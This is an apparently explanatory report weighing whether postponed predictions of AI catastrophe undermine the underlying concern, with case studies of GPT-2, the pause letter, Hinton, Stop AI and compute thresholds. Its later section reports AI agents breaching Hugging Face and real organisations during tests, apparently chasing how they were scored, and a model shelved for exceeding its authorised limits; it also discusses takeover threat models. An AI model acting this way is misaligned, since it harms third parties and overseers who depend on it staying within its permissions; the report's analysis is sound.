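# The Lucy-and-football objection: do postponed predictions of AI catastrophe count against the concern itself?

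## What is the objection, and who makes it?

The Lucy-and-football objection is that people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) keep postponing the date, and that their warnings deserve less belief with each postponement. White House officials, newspaper columnists and AI researchers have all made some version of it. Those who give the warnings usually answer that they never claimed to know the timing, and that a delay does not remove the danger.

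The name refers to a joke in Charles Schulz's newspaper comic strip *Peanuts*. Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick, then pulls it away as he reaches it. Schulz repeated the joke nearly every year, and according to the Schulz Museum, Charlie Brown keeps trying even though he knows what she will do. The name covers a family of arguments, and people who make them often use a different image or none.

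The better-known image is Aesop's boy who cried wolf. The boy tricks his village with false alarms until nobody believes him, and when a wolf does come, the villagers ignore his shouts and it eats the sheep. Their disbelief is reasonable given his record, but they lose the flock anyway. Charlie Brown, by contrast, should stop running at the football and would lose nothing by stopping. Someone who compares AI forecasts to Lucy's promises has therefore more or less assumed that no catastrophe is coming, while someone who chooses the wolf story has admitted that one might be. Both stories also cast the person at fault as a trickster, which is unfair to a forecaster who honestly expected things to go faster than they did.

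The objection is aimed at the claim that AI much more capable than people would carry a substantial risk of catastrophe if companies built it without better safeguards. This report calls that claim "the concern". Catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Critics call people who hold the concern "doomers", though many of those people prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety.

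Many of the forecasts in this dispute give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence rather than for catastrophe. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of it. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a collection of interviews written for MIT Technology Review in late 2025, calls AGI a "slippery concept" and settles on technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. Some writers add that the system must learn from as few examples as a person needs. The same forecast can easily be right under one definition and wrong under another.

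A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A full timeline spreads probability over many dates, but newspapers usually report the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and readers tend to mistake it for a deadline. A forecaster whose median for AGI is the end of 2030 thinks there is an even chance that it won't exist by then, so its absence at the start of 2031 wouldn't be very surprising.

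### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the objection has five steps:

1. Forecasters predicted an AI catastrophe by certain dates.
2. Those dates passed without one.
3. The forecasters moved the dates.
4. A source that keeps doing this is unreliable.
5. So the danger is probably unreal.

Anyone can check steps 1 to 3 against the record. Step 4 is the sort of judgement people make all the time, for instance about builders.

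Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 alone. If an unreliable forecaster predicts rain, it makes sense to disregard his forecast and go back to judging by the clouds, which may well be a sign of rain. To conclude that the danger is probably unreal because one source is unreliable, a critic also needs to show that the source's word was most of the reason for believing in the danger, or that the other reasons are weak.

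The word "dates" also changes meaning. In step 1 it means dates for a catastrophe, but in step 3 critics very often mean dates for AGI.

### Four claims that end up on the same list

Lists of failed doom predictions mix up at least four kinds of claim: predicted dates for powerful AI, predicted dates for catastrophe, warnings about a particular model, and the claim that sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

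In August 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who runs the Future of Life Institute, told a reporter for The Atlantic's *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), "We're two years away from something we could lose control over." If no such system exists by August 2027, Tegmark will have been wrong about the speed of progress, but he did not say that anyone would be dead by then. People who sell AI make the same kind of forecast, but optimistically. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) made the Lucy complaint about them, noting that tech leaders promised incredible advances within a few years when ChatGPT arrived and were promising the same thing two years later. A missed date for AGI therefore counts against the enthusiasts at least as much as against those who are worried about it.

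Dates for catastrophe are rarer, and they get distorted when people repeat them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports the post and the support Coxon received from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who still works at Anthropic. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", a period that runs to about 2036.

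Later that month, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), in The Irish Times, reported that an Anthropic "whistleblower" had forecast a more than 10 per cent chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup. The article seems to have combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, producing a forecast that neither of them made. Someone will probably cite it in 2031 as a failed prediction.

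Critics raise the same objection to scenarios. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and later wipes out humanity. In an alternative ending, governments step in and people survive. Kokotajlo has consistently said that the scenario is one possible future, not a prophecy, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. That's a fair point, but it's understandable that readers treat the year in the title as a predicted date.

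Warnings about a particular model are a separate case. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it worried about disinformation and similar misuse. Critics still cite this as a failed prediction of doom. OpenAI may have been too cautious, but it had not warned that the model could end the world.

That leaves the conditional claim, and the plainest example is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title contains no date. Somebody could believe every word of it and expect superintelligence in 2090. (Whether anything could ever count against such a claim is a fair worry, and a separate one from postponement.)

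### What a missed date can count against

One test sorts most of this out. An observation counts against a claim only if the observation was less to be expected were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

The updated odds of the claim are the odds you gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0 reduces them to zero.

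Someone who says that AI will certainly kill everyone by the end of 2030 assigns zero probability to anyone being alive in 2031. The ratio is therefore zero, and anyone alive in 2031 can disregard him.

Hubinger's estimate is harder to disprove. Suppose a reader starts at even odds between Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10 per cent over the decade, and no risk at all. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, that outcome had a probability of 0.9 on Hubinger's view and 1 on the other, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. The reader's belief in Hubinger's figure falls from 50 per cent to about 47, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it.

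Suppose 2027 ends with no AGI, and so with nobody killed by one. That is little or no evidence about the conditional claim that AGI would be deadly if built, because people who accept the claim and people who reject it both expected to survive a year without AGI. The likelihood ratio is 1 or very close to it. The behaviour of the systems that companies actually build could change how likely the claim is. If a theory implies that models grow more dangerous as they grow more capable, then each stronger model that turns out harmless is a bit of evidence against that theory, and each one that does something alarming is a bit of evidence for it.

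Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to check in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert forecasters were often vague and rarely held to account, proposed tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford drily calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans, since people could see it proved wrong but nobody would be left to see it proved right.

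Tetlock is now involved in a project that offers one way round this, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People will be around to see whether the smaller disasters happen, which may provide evidence about the bigger ones. The forecasters currently put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

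### The critics disagree with each other

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, gave one of the milder versions of the objection while moderating a roundtable at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing how warnings lose their force with an audience, which would happen in the same way if the danger were real. He did not conclude that there was no danger. His observation is evidence against claims that those particular systems would end the world, but only weak evidence against claims about much stronger ones.

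David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, went further. On 9 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval, argued that doomers had been wrong about how AI would progress, and cited no missed date. He said they had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept leapfrogging one another, and models were specialising in different things. He called the situation "Goldilocks", with five major American companies competing and no single one in control.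 He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", a caveat people tend to omit when they quote him.

A close race counts against the prediction that take-off would be well under way by the summer of 2025, and a little against views on which the front-runner's lead starts to compound early. But before any take-off begins, people who expect one and people who don't can both expect a close race. Even a race that stayed close forever would rule out only one route to disaster, because five companies with comparable models could each build a dangerous one.

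Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, criticized the predicted timing instead. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Events did prove it wrong if "imminent" means in 2025, but one disappointing model release in August 2025 could hardly do so if it means within five or ten years.

In *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about people who say that events have refuted "imminent" AGI. When pressed, they often turn out to mean AGI within a very narrow window, yet they argue for policy as if AGI were certainly decades away. He compared them to someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is likely coming, notices in February 2020 that nobody he knows has it, and concludes that the warning was a false alarm.

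Sacks and Krishnan always drew a policy conclusion from the objection, that if the predictions were wrong, government shouldn't act on them. By January 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026), Sacks was equating the case for more safety infrastructure with a wilful surrender of the race for AI dominance. That August he accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. A missed date isn't enough to justify the policy conclusion. People insure their houses against fires that they think unlikely, so a critic who wants no safety rules has to argue that the risk is tiny or that the rules cost too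 much.

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, makes another complaint. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes Mock at length as saying that the doomers' predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong", in the sense that "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize". Mock's explanation is political, though the complaint sounds like the full Lucy objection. Mock says doomers assume that the political world is stable and that officials are game pieces who will respond sensibly to a careful argument. In Mock's view, they didn't reckon with someone like Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who heard that AI was the hinge of history and wanted it for himself.

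The passage contains no example of a dated prediction that failed. It gives a decent reason to distrust the doomers' political judgement, but much less reason to think that powerful AI would be safe. If anything, a world in which impulsive officials try to seize the technology is a worse place to build it.

Marcus himself accepts most of the objection's criticism of the forecasters but rejects step 5 outright, which Sacks would hate. He has long thought that forecasts of AGI in two or three years were "widely off the mark", and he thinks that the doomers who repeated them hurt their own cause. They wanted to slow AI down, but in his view, by telling everyone that language models were about to change the world, they gave the companies free publicity, helped make them rich and convinced governments that they had to have the technology. Citing the boy who cried wolf, he now fears that people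 may not believe the warnings "when true AGI does arrive"; his "when" implies that he expects AGI to come. He says that he fully agrees with the doomers about wanting to prepare, and that even ten or twenty years is "not a lot".

He has also made a dated prediction of his own. In a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025, he listed the failings of language models, including made-up facts, illegal chess moves and poor planning, and wrote that expecting all of them to be fixed within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends in the summer of 2028, and he has as much at stake in that date as Tegmark has in August 2027.

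Some critics point to the record of other doom predictions rather than to the AI doomers' own. James Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts AI at the end of "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds a common pattern in predictions of technological doom but allows that each one needs to be judged by its own reasoning.

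### "It isn't about imminence"

The 20 people Obsolete interviewed for its piece all study or advocate AI safety and governance. At the time, GPT-5 had disappointed many users, investors were talking about a bubble, and Sacks and Krishnan had declared victory. Most of those asked about their timelines to dangerous systems said they had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. None of this had shaken the interviewees' basic commitment. Kokotajlo called the Sacks and Krishnan posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

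Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the objection most directly, saying that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people long expected AGI to be many decades away, and that most estimates now fall somewhere between the next few years and the next twenty. If AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, she said, it would be an enormous deal, and "We should have a lot of people working on this."

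This is a good answer to Krishnan. If the reason to worry is that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people, that reason still holds if the system will arrive in 2035 rather than 2028. It's also a good answer to Toner's particular point, since research that made sense with AGI 15 years away still makes sense with AGI 20 years away.

The reply works less well as a description of how people on Russell's side talk. Soares told The Atlantic that "We've run out of time" to put safeguards in place, and Coxon's post got its force from the words "by the end of the decade". Someone who asks the public for drastic measures this year, saying the danger is a year or two away, has made imminence part of the case, and that part is weaker if the year passes quietly. The reply also doesn't answer Marcus's complaint that false urgency does harm even when the underlying worry is sound.

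By November 2026, the people who had thanked God for more time had reason to think they had less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that the dates people feared were moving earlier, partly because the research group METR had reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't really check this. Kokotajlo now thinks the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will come "in 2027 after all".

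Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones treats that as an outlier even among the worried, most of whom still give timelines in years. Christiano's six months end in May 2027. If neither event has happened by then, it will be hard to settle how wrong he was, because he put no number on "a reasonable chance".

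## Which warnings about AI have failed, and which have come true?

Anyone who says AI doomers keep predicting catastrophes ought to be able to name a few of the predictions. At the end of 2024, a blogger who shares the concern about AI asked Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that events had since refuted. The blogger had noticed that people who accused the AI safety movement of crying wolf never seemed to cite any.

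Nothing came back that fitted. People sent in GPT-2, some strict rules that campaigners had proposed, a claim that the protest group Stop AI had supposedly made and then deleted, and complaints about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named dates when he was young but has since repeatedly refused to. (The blogger thought the refusal was either to his credit or "a ginormous cop-out".)

That is some evidence that specific, failed predictions of AI catastrophe are rare, because critics would have enjoyed posting them. But it isn't very strong, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the blogger's followers leaned towards the blogger's side. A hostile critic who spent a few days searching might have found more.

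The definition also narrowed the count, because a prediction qualified only if it was specific and had already failed. That excluded "We'll all be dead by 2030", which can't fail before 2030, and "this could kill us at any moment", which can't fail at all. A movement could therefore frighten people every week for years without making a prediction that counted. In the comments under the blogger's write-up, a researcher complained that a popular anonymous account had made a laboratory experiment sound as if a model had tried to escape in the real world. Another reader replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. The blogger agreed that the account tended to sensationalise but didn't want to call that crying wolf, and then wondered whether the definition was "too pedantic", which it probably was.

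Unlike most people in this argument, the blogger accepted a deadline. The blogger thinks it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't arrived within ten years at the most. That deadline falls in early 2035.

### GPT-2

The oldest of the usual examples comes from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2 and explained why the company was withholding the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could write about a page of coherent text on a familiar subject, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI thought people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company released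 a much smaller version instead, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

The warning was that people could use the model to make fakes and spam. It gave no date or probability.

Many researchers thought OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 was silly, and the criticism began about a day after the alarm was raised. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who work on language. Some of them said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention.

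OpenAI then checked whether its warning was right, which is unusual for people who issue warnings. Over nine months it released larger and larger versions while outside partners studied them. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the full model, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any extremists doing it. In a survey by partners at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI counted this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Other groups had released bigger models in the meantime, so the delay can't have prevented very much.

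The warning was more or less a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was correct about where language models were heading. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and it later added that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. The text did improve in these ways, and machine-written phishing and fake articles are now common. People who defend the delay as good sense should still admit that the world would have been fine without it.

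### The pause letter

Critics also cite the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Published on 22 March 2023, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the labs carried on. They have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and humanity has survived, so critics conclude that the letter was wrong.

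The alarming passages in the open letter calling for a pause are nearly all questions rather than predictions. The letter asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace us, or let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. It says that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks", but it never claims that the next model would be the dangerous one. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the institute expected AGI "sooner than many expected" but might be mistaken. It also said that the rules the institute wanted would take longer than six months to arrange. Six months was the length of the requested pause, and critics who treat it as a countdown to disaster have misread it.

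Two of the letter's claims can be checked. The first was that no one, including the people who built these systems, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. The events of 2026 support that description of 2023 fairly well. The second was that the need for action was urgent. The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now." Three and a half years of further training without a catastrophe count somewhat against this judgement, but it's hard to say how much, because the letter gave no figure for the risk of continuing. The institute might also reply that the point of starting early was to have rules ready for much stronger systems, which would make it too soon to judge.

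Yudkowsky thought the letter far too mild. His article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, called for an end to all large training runs and a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was willing to have a rogue data centre destroyed to enforce these measures. He set no date for the catastrophe either, but his proposals suggest that he didn't consider it remote.

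The institute issued another statement in 2025, asking for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that companies can build it safely, and strong public support. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the statement says leading companies are trying to build such systems within "the coming decade", or by about 2035. That is the companies' goal, so missing it would count mostly against them.

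### Hinton's five to twenty years

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom newspapers call the godfather of AI, is often accused of crying wolf. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported in May 2023 that Hinton was having serious second thoughts about his life's work. He had previously expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to become smarter than people, but now said 5 to 20, without much confidence. In an interview that Technology Times carried, he said he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years.

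Hinton's range of five to twenty years from May 2023 runs from 2028 to 2043. It hadn't begun by the end of 2026, so it's too early to say his prediction has failed. The blogger who asked Twitter for failed predictions said nobody could credibly accuse Hinton of crying wolf until 2043, but that is too generous. If AI is still clearly less capable than people in 2040, most of the range will have passed, and it will be reasonable to doubt his prediction without waiting another three years.

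Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years is also less certain than it sounds. Analytics India Magazine quotes a later lecture in which he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. That makes 20 years his median, not his outer limit. People who heard the range probably thought he was fairly sure it would happen within 20 years.

The Lucy comparison fits Hinton in one respect, which is that his predicted dates have moved later. In August 2025, CNN's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) quoted him as saying that "a reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years". Taken literally, that's 2030 to 2045. Both ends of the range had moved by about two years and three months, the time since his earlier forecast. It would be petty to make much of this, since a fifteen-year range with such round numbers obviously isn't accurate to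 within two years. But if he is still saying five to twenty in 2033, the critics will have a good case.

All of these figures are for AI smarter than people. A press release by Stop AI (2025) gives a second-hand figure for something nearer to catastrophe. It attributes to Hinton a 50 per cent chance that AI will try to take over the world in the next five to twenty years. That estimate includes attempts that fail, and Stop AI wants the number to be high.

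### Stop AI

Stop AI blockades the offices of AI companies and wants a permanent ban on AGI. A reply on Twitter alleged that the group had once claimed on its website that every model trained with more than 10^23 operations risked a sudden takeoff and human extinction, and had demanded that companies delete all such models. According to the reply, the group later took the claim down. The blogger couldn't confirm this but wasn't surprised. If Stop AI did say this, it was wrong by a wide margin, since ordinary models had passed that amount of computing by 2023 and none has caused human extinction.

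Stop AI has since circulated a proposal that governments immediately destroy any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Under the proposal, the cap would then fall to 10^12, which it likens to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But the Watson figure is a speed, measured in operations per second, while the cap applies to the total used in training, and an ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. The lower cap would eliminate nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI seems partly aware of this, since it says the networks should be removed slowly "to prevent infrastructure collapse", but it adds that collapse would be better than extinction.

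The proposal says that AI could start improving itself "any moment now". The July 2025 press release, headed "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", says that the danger "might well be imminent" and calls o3, a model OpenAI had unveiled the previous December, "potentially AGI". The model was not AGI, at least by the definition the press release borrows from OpenAI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

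Each of these statements contains a "could", a "might" or a "potentially", so none is strictly false, but they were bad guides to what would happen next. Someone who trusted the press release would have expected something dramatic within months, and ought to trust the next one less.

Stop AI answers that if five years go by without AGI, "then that is fine", because we would survive wrongly expecting AGI soon but not wrongly expecting it late. This has some merit as a reason for precaution, and people think about fire alarms the same way. But it would have justified the same press release in 2015 or any other year, whatever the evidence, so the warning doesn't help anyone judge whether the danger is close.

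Stop AI is the clearest case on the list of someone crying wolf, but the group doesn't speak for most people who hold the concern. One of its organisers wrote a post in October 2024 called *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. In the comments, a reader who admired the protest begged the group to drop its claim that extinction was more than 99 per cent likely, because even natural allies would have to disown it. Others called some of its arguments crankery.

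### Is a proposed rule a prediction?

Many statements that critics call failed predictions are proposed limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is much easier to measure than danger, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQ called it a good proxy for how powerful a model is.

Some of the proposed compute limits now look too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP as ones that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits, strict security, and a commitment by developers to withdraw any model they couldn't prove trustworthy. That summer Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after the release of GPT-5,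 makes the point more generally. Companies have trained models beyond 10^26 FLOP, the "supposed threshold of danger", and some of these are free to download. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have released models above 10^25, often with little safety training, and there have been "no worldwide Pentagon hacks".

Defenders reply that a rule isn't a prediction. A town that sets a 20 mph limit outside a school isn't predicting that the next driver to do 25 will kill a child, and a year without deaths doesn't show that the limit was foolish. This is right, and it answers critics who only list the thresholds and point out that no catastrophe has followed.

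It doesn't get the proposers off entirely, because a limit does imply a judgement about danger. Let p be the chance that a model above the line causes a catastrophe, H the harm that the catastrophe would do, and C the cost of applying the rule to that model. The rule is worth having if

p × H > C, or in other words p > C ÷ H.

Whoever draws a line is therefore committed to p being at least C ÷ H above it. If H is the death of everyone and C is the price of an audit, p can be tiny. Suppose a proposer thought that each model above the line had one chance in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe, and companies then released a hundred such models. The chance that all of them would turn out harmless was 0.9999^100, or about 99 per cent, so the quiet that followed is just what the proposer expected. Now suppose the proposer had thought the chance was one in ten. Even thirty harmless models in a row would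 have had a probability of only 0.9^30, about 4 per cent, and that proposer has some explaining to do. (Both sums treat the models as independent, which is too simple. If one model with a given design is harmless, similar ones probably are too.)

How demanding a proposed rule is gives a rough indication of how dangerous its proposers think the models are. Someone who thinks a model is almost certainly safe could still ask the company to file a report or admit an auditor. Demanding that governments destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, at the risk of infrastructure collapse, makes little sense unless models at that level pose a considerable danger. In principle, someone could demand this over a one-in-a-million risk if they thought extinction bad enough, but Stop AI's proposal gives a different reason, which is that a model as general as GPT-4 could in principle automate AI research and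 quickly lead to superintelligence. People have now used GPT-4 and many equally capable models for more than three years without this happening, which counts against Stop AI's judgement whether or not one calls it a prediction.

The Future Society's lower limit was a simpler mistake, because models above it were in public use before the report came out. The blogger, who otherwise insisted on distinguishing rules from predictions, conceded the mistake and said it added to the impression of crying wolf.

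Critics overreach too when they say a compute threshold is proven safe because models have passed it without causing harm. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, which is why Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling to fall over the years. Stop AI says much the same about its cap. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 is therefore poor evidence about one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028. The record does show that compute is a crude measure of danger, which should concern people who want to write compute limits into law.

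The proposed compute thresholds come from different people who wanted different things to happen at the threshold, so there is no reason to expect the numbers to agree, even if side by side they look like a football moving backwards. One group wanted models audited, for example, while another wanted them destroyed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in *Close the Gates* (2023) for an indefinite hard limit on training compute, so that nobody would irrevocably build superhuman general AI "in the next few years". Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* uses a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is a hundred times Stop AI's figure and ten thousand times The Future Society's lower one.

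### What the concern led people to expect before any catastrophe

A catastrophe can settle the matter only once, so it's more useful to ask what people who hold the concern expected to see beforehand. Hinton gave one answer in 2023, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. He said an AI pursuing some goal would "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost anything else. He also thought that AI much smarter than people would be able to manipulate them into doing what it couldn't do directly.

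In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, searches the record from 2023 to 2025 for three things he takes the catastrophe argument to need. These are sustained self-improvement by AI systems, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and can't be fixed. (A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended.) He reports finding none of them. He says that experiments in self-improvement made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people came up with every important new design. The models' best-known fault was sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, which he considers the opposite of the cold pursuit of power that the theory predicts.

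Some of this was a fair description of 2025, when no model had redesigned itself without human help. Other parts of the paper are weaker than they look. One graph shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi plotted performance predicted from training compute by a known formula, not measured results. The formula gives a smooth line whenever compute grows smoothly, so the graph couldn't have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. Another graph shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose nearly fivefold. He reads this as diminishing returns, but by 2025 the best models were close to the exam's maximum mark, which left little room for further gains.

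El Louadi also relies heavily on the sixty years that have passed since the statistician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion. He argues that because none has happened, people should lower their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is in the near future. But Good's argument was about machines that could design machines better than human engineers can. For most of those sixty years no computer could write a decent paragraph, so nobody on either side expected an explosion, and its absence is very weak evidence. Only the last few years provide much evidence. Near the end, El Louadi does allow that data through 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

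The paper sorts risks into "observable" and "speculative" and, oddly, lists "300M+ jobs at risk" among the observable ones as a current impact. People still have those jobs, so the figure is a forecast, and he holds it to an easier standard than he applies to Yudkowsky.

### The record since

Several events in the year after El Louadi finished his paper counted against it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't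 reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These events can be read reassuringly as the result of badly set up tests. The agents were supposed to hack, and Anthropic said that its tests were misconfigured. A model that attacks a real company because somebody failed to isolate the exercise is less sinister than one that breaks out deliberately. On this view, the companies need better engineers, and worries about science-fiction scenarios can wait.

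The other interpretation is that they are examples of what Hinton was talking about. Agents with a goal went after something that would help them reach it, even though it belonged to somebody else. Nobody had asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and someone who accepted El Louadi's picture of models as excessively deferential to people would not have expected it.

These two accounts are compatible, and both are probably true. The tests were poorly configured, and the agents took advantage of that. If poor configuration is the only cause, the breaches should stop once the companies have fixed their tests. If the agents' way of pursuing goals is also to blame, similar incidents should keep happening in new places. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slight evidence that the agents' way of pursuing goals is part of the problem, since OpenAI already had a very public reason to be careful and its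 newest model still overstepped. But OpenAI's decision to shelve the model after finding this fault is also what we would expect if Freethink's essay is right. The essay argues that companies make technology safe as they build it because nobody would use a car that turned right when the driver wanted to go left.

None of this amounts to a bid for lasting power, since wanting to know how one is being marked is a fairly modest motive. So El Louadi's finding on lethal misalignment still stands, but what he says about autonomy needs revising. The evidence on self-improvement is less clear. METR reported that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before, though the most important evidence was redacted. This suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, which is still some way short of a model redesigning itself unaided.

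But many of the predicted harms haven't happened. No AI has killed a large number of people or taken permanent control of anything important. Freethink's essay cites fears from around 2023 that AI would soon eliminate whole classes of jobs, and describes companies struggling to adopt it, as they did with every earlier kind of software.

Biological weapons are perhaps the most useful case, because researchers have tested experimentally whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute noted in a 2023 FAQ that researchers had got a drug-design model to propose new biochemical weapons, and people have worried ever since that chatbots would also let amateurs do the laboratory work. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6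 per cent of those without it. It was therefore wrong to expect the chatbots of the time to turn beginners into competent biologists.

So few people finished in either group that the trial would have struggled to detect a modest benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, so its null result is weak reassurance about later models, which are considerably stronger. Still, this debate needs more studies like it that measure a feared effect before anyone gets hurt.

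| Warning | Date | What it said | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | February 2019 | People could use such models for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Little sign of misuse of GPT-2 in its first nine months; true of later models |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | Labs are racing to build systems nobody can reliably control, and should pause for at least six months | No pause and no catastrophe; the claim about control looks stronger after 2026 |
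| Yudkowsky in TIME | 2023 | Shut down all large training runs | No shutdown and no catastrophe; the article set no date |
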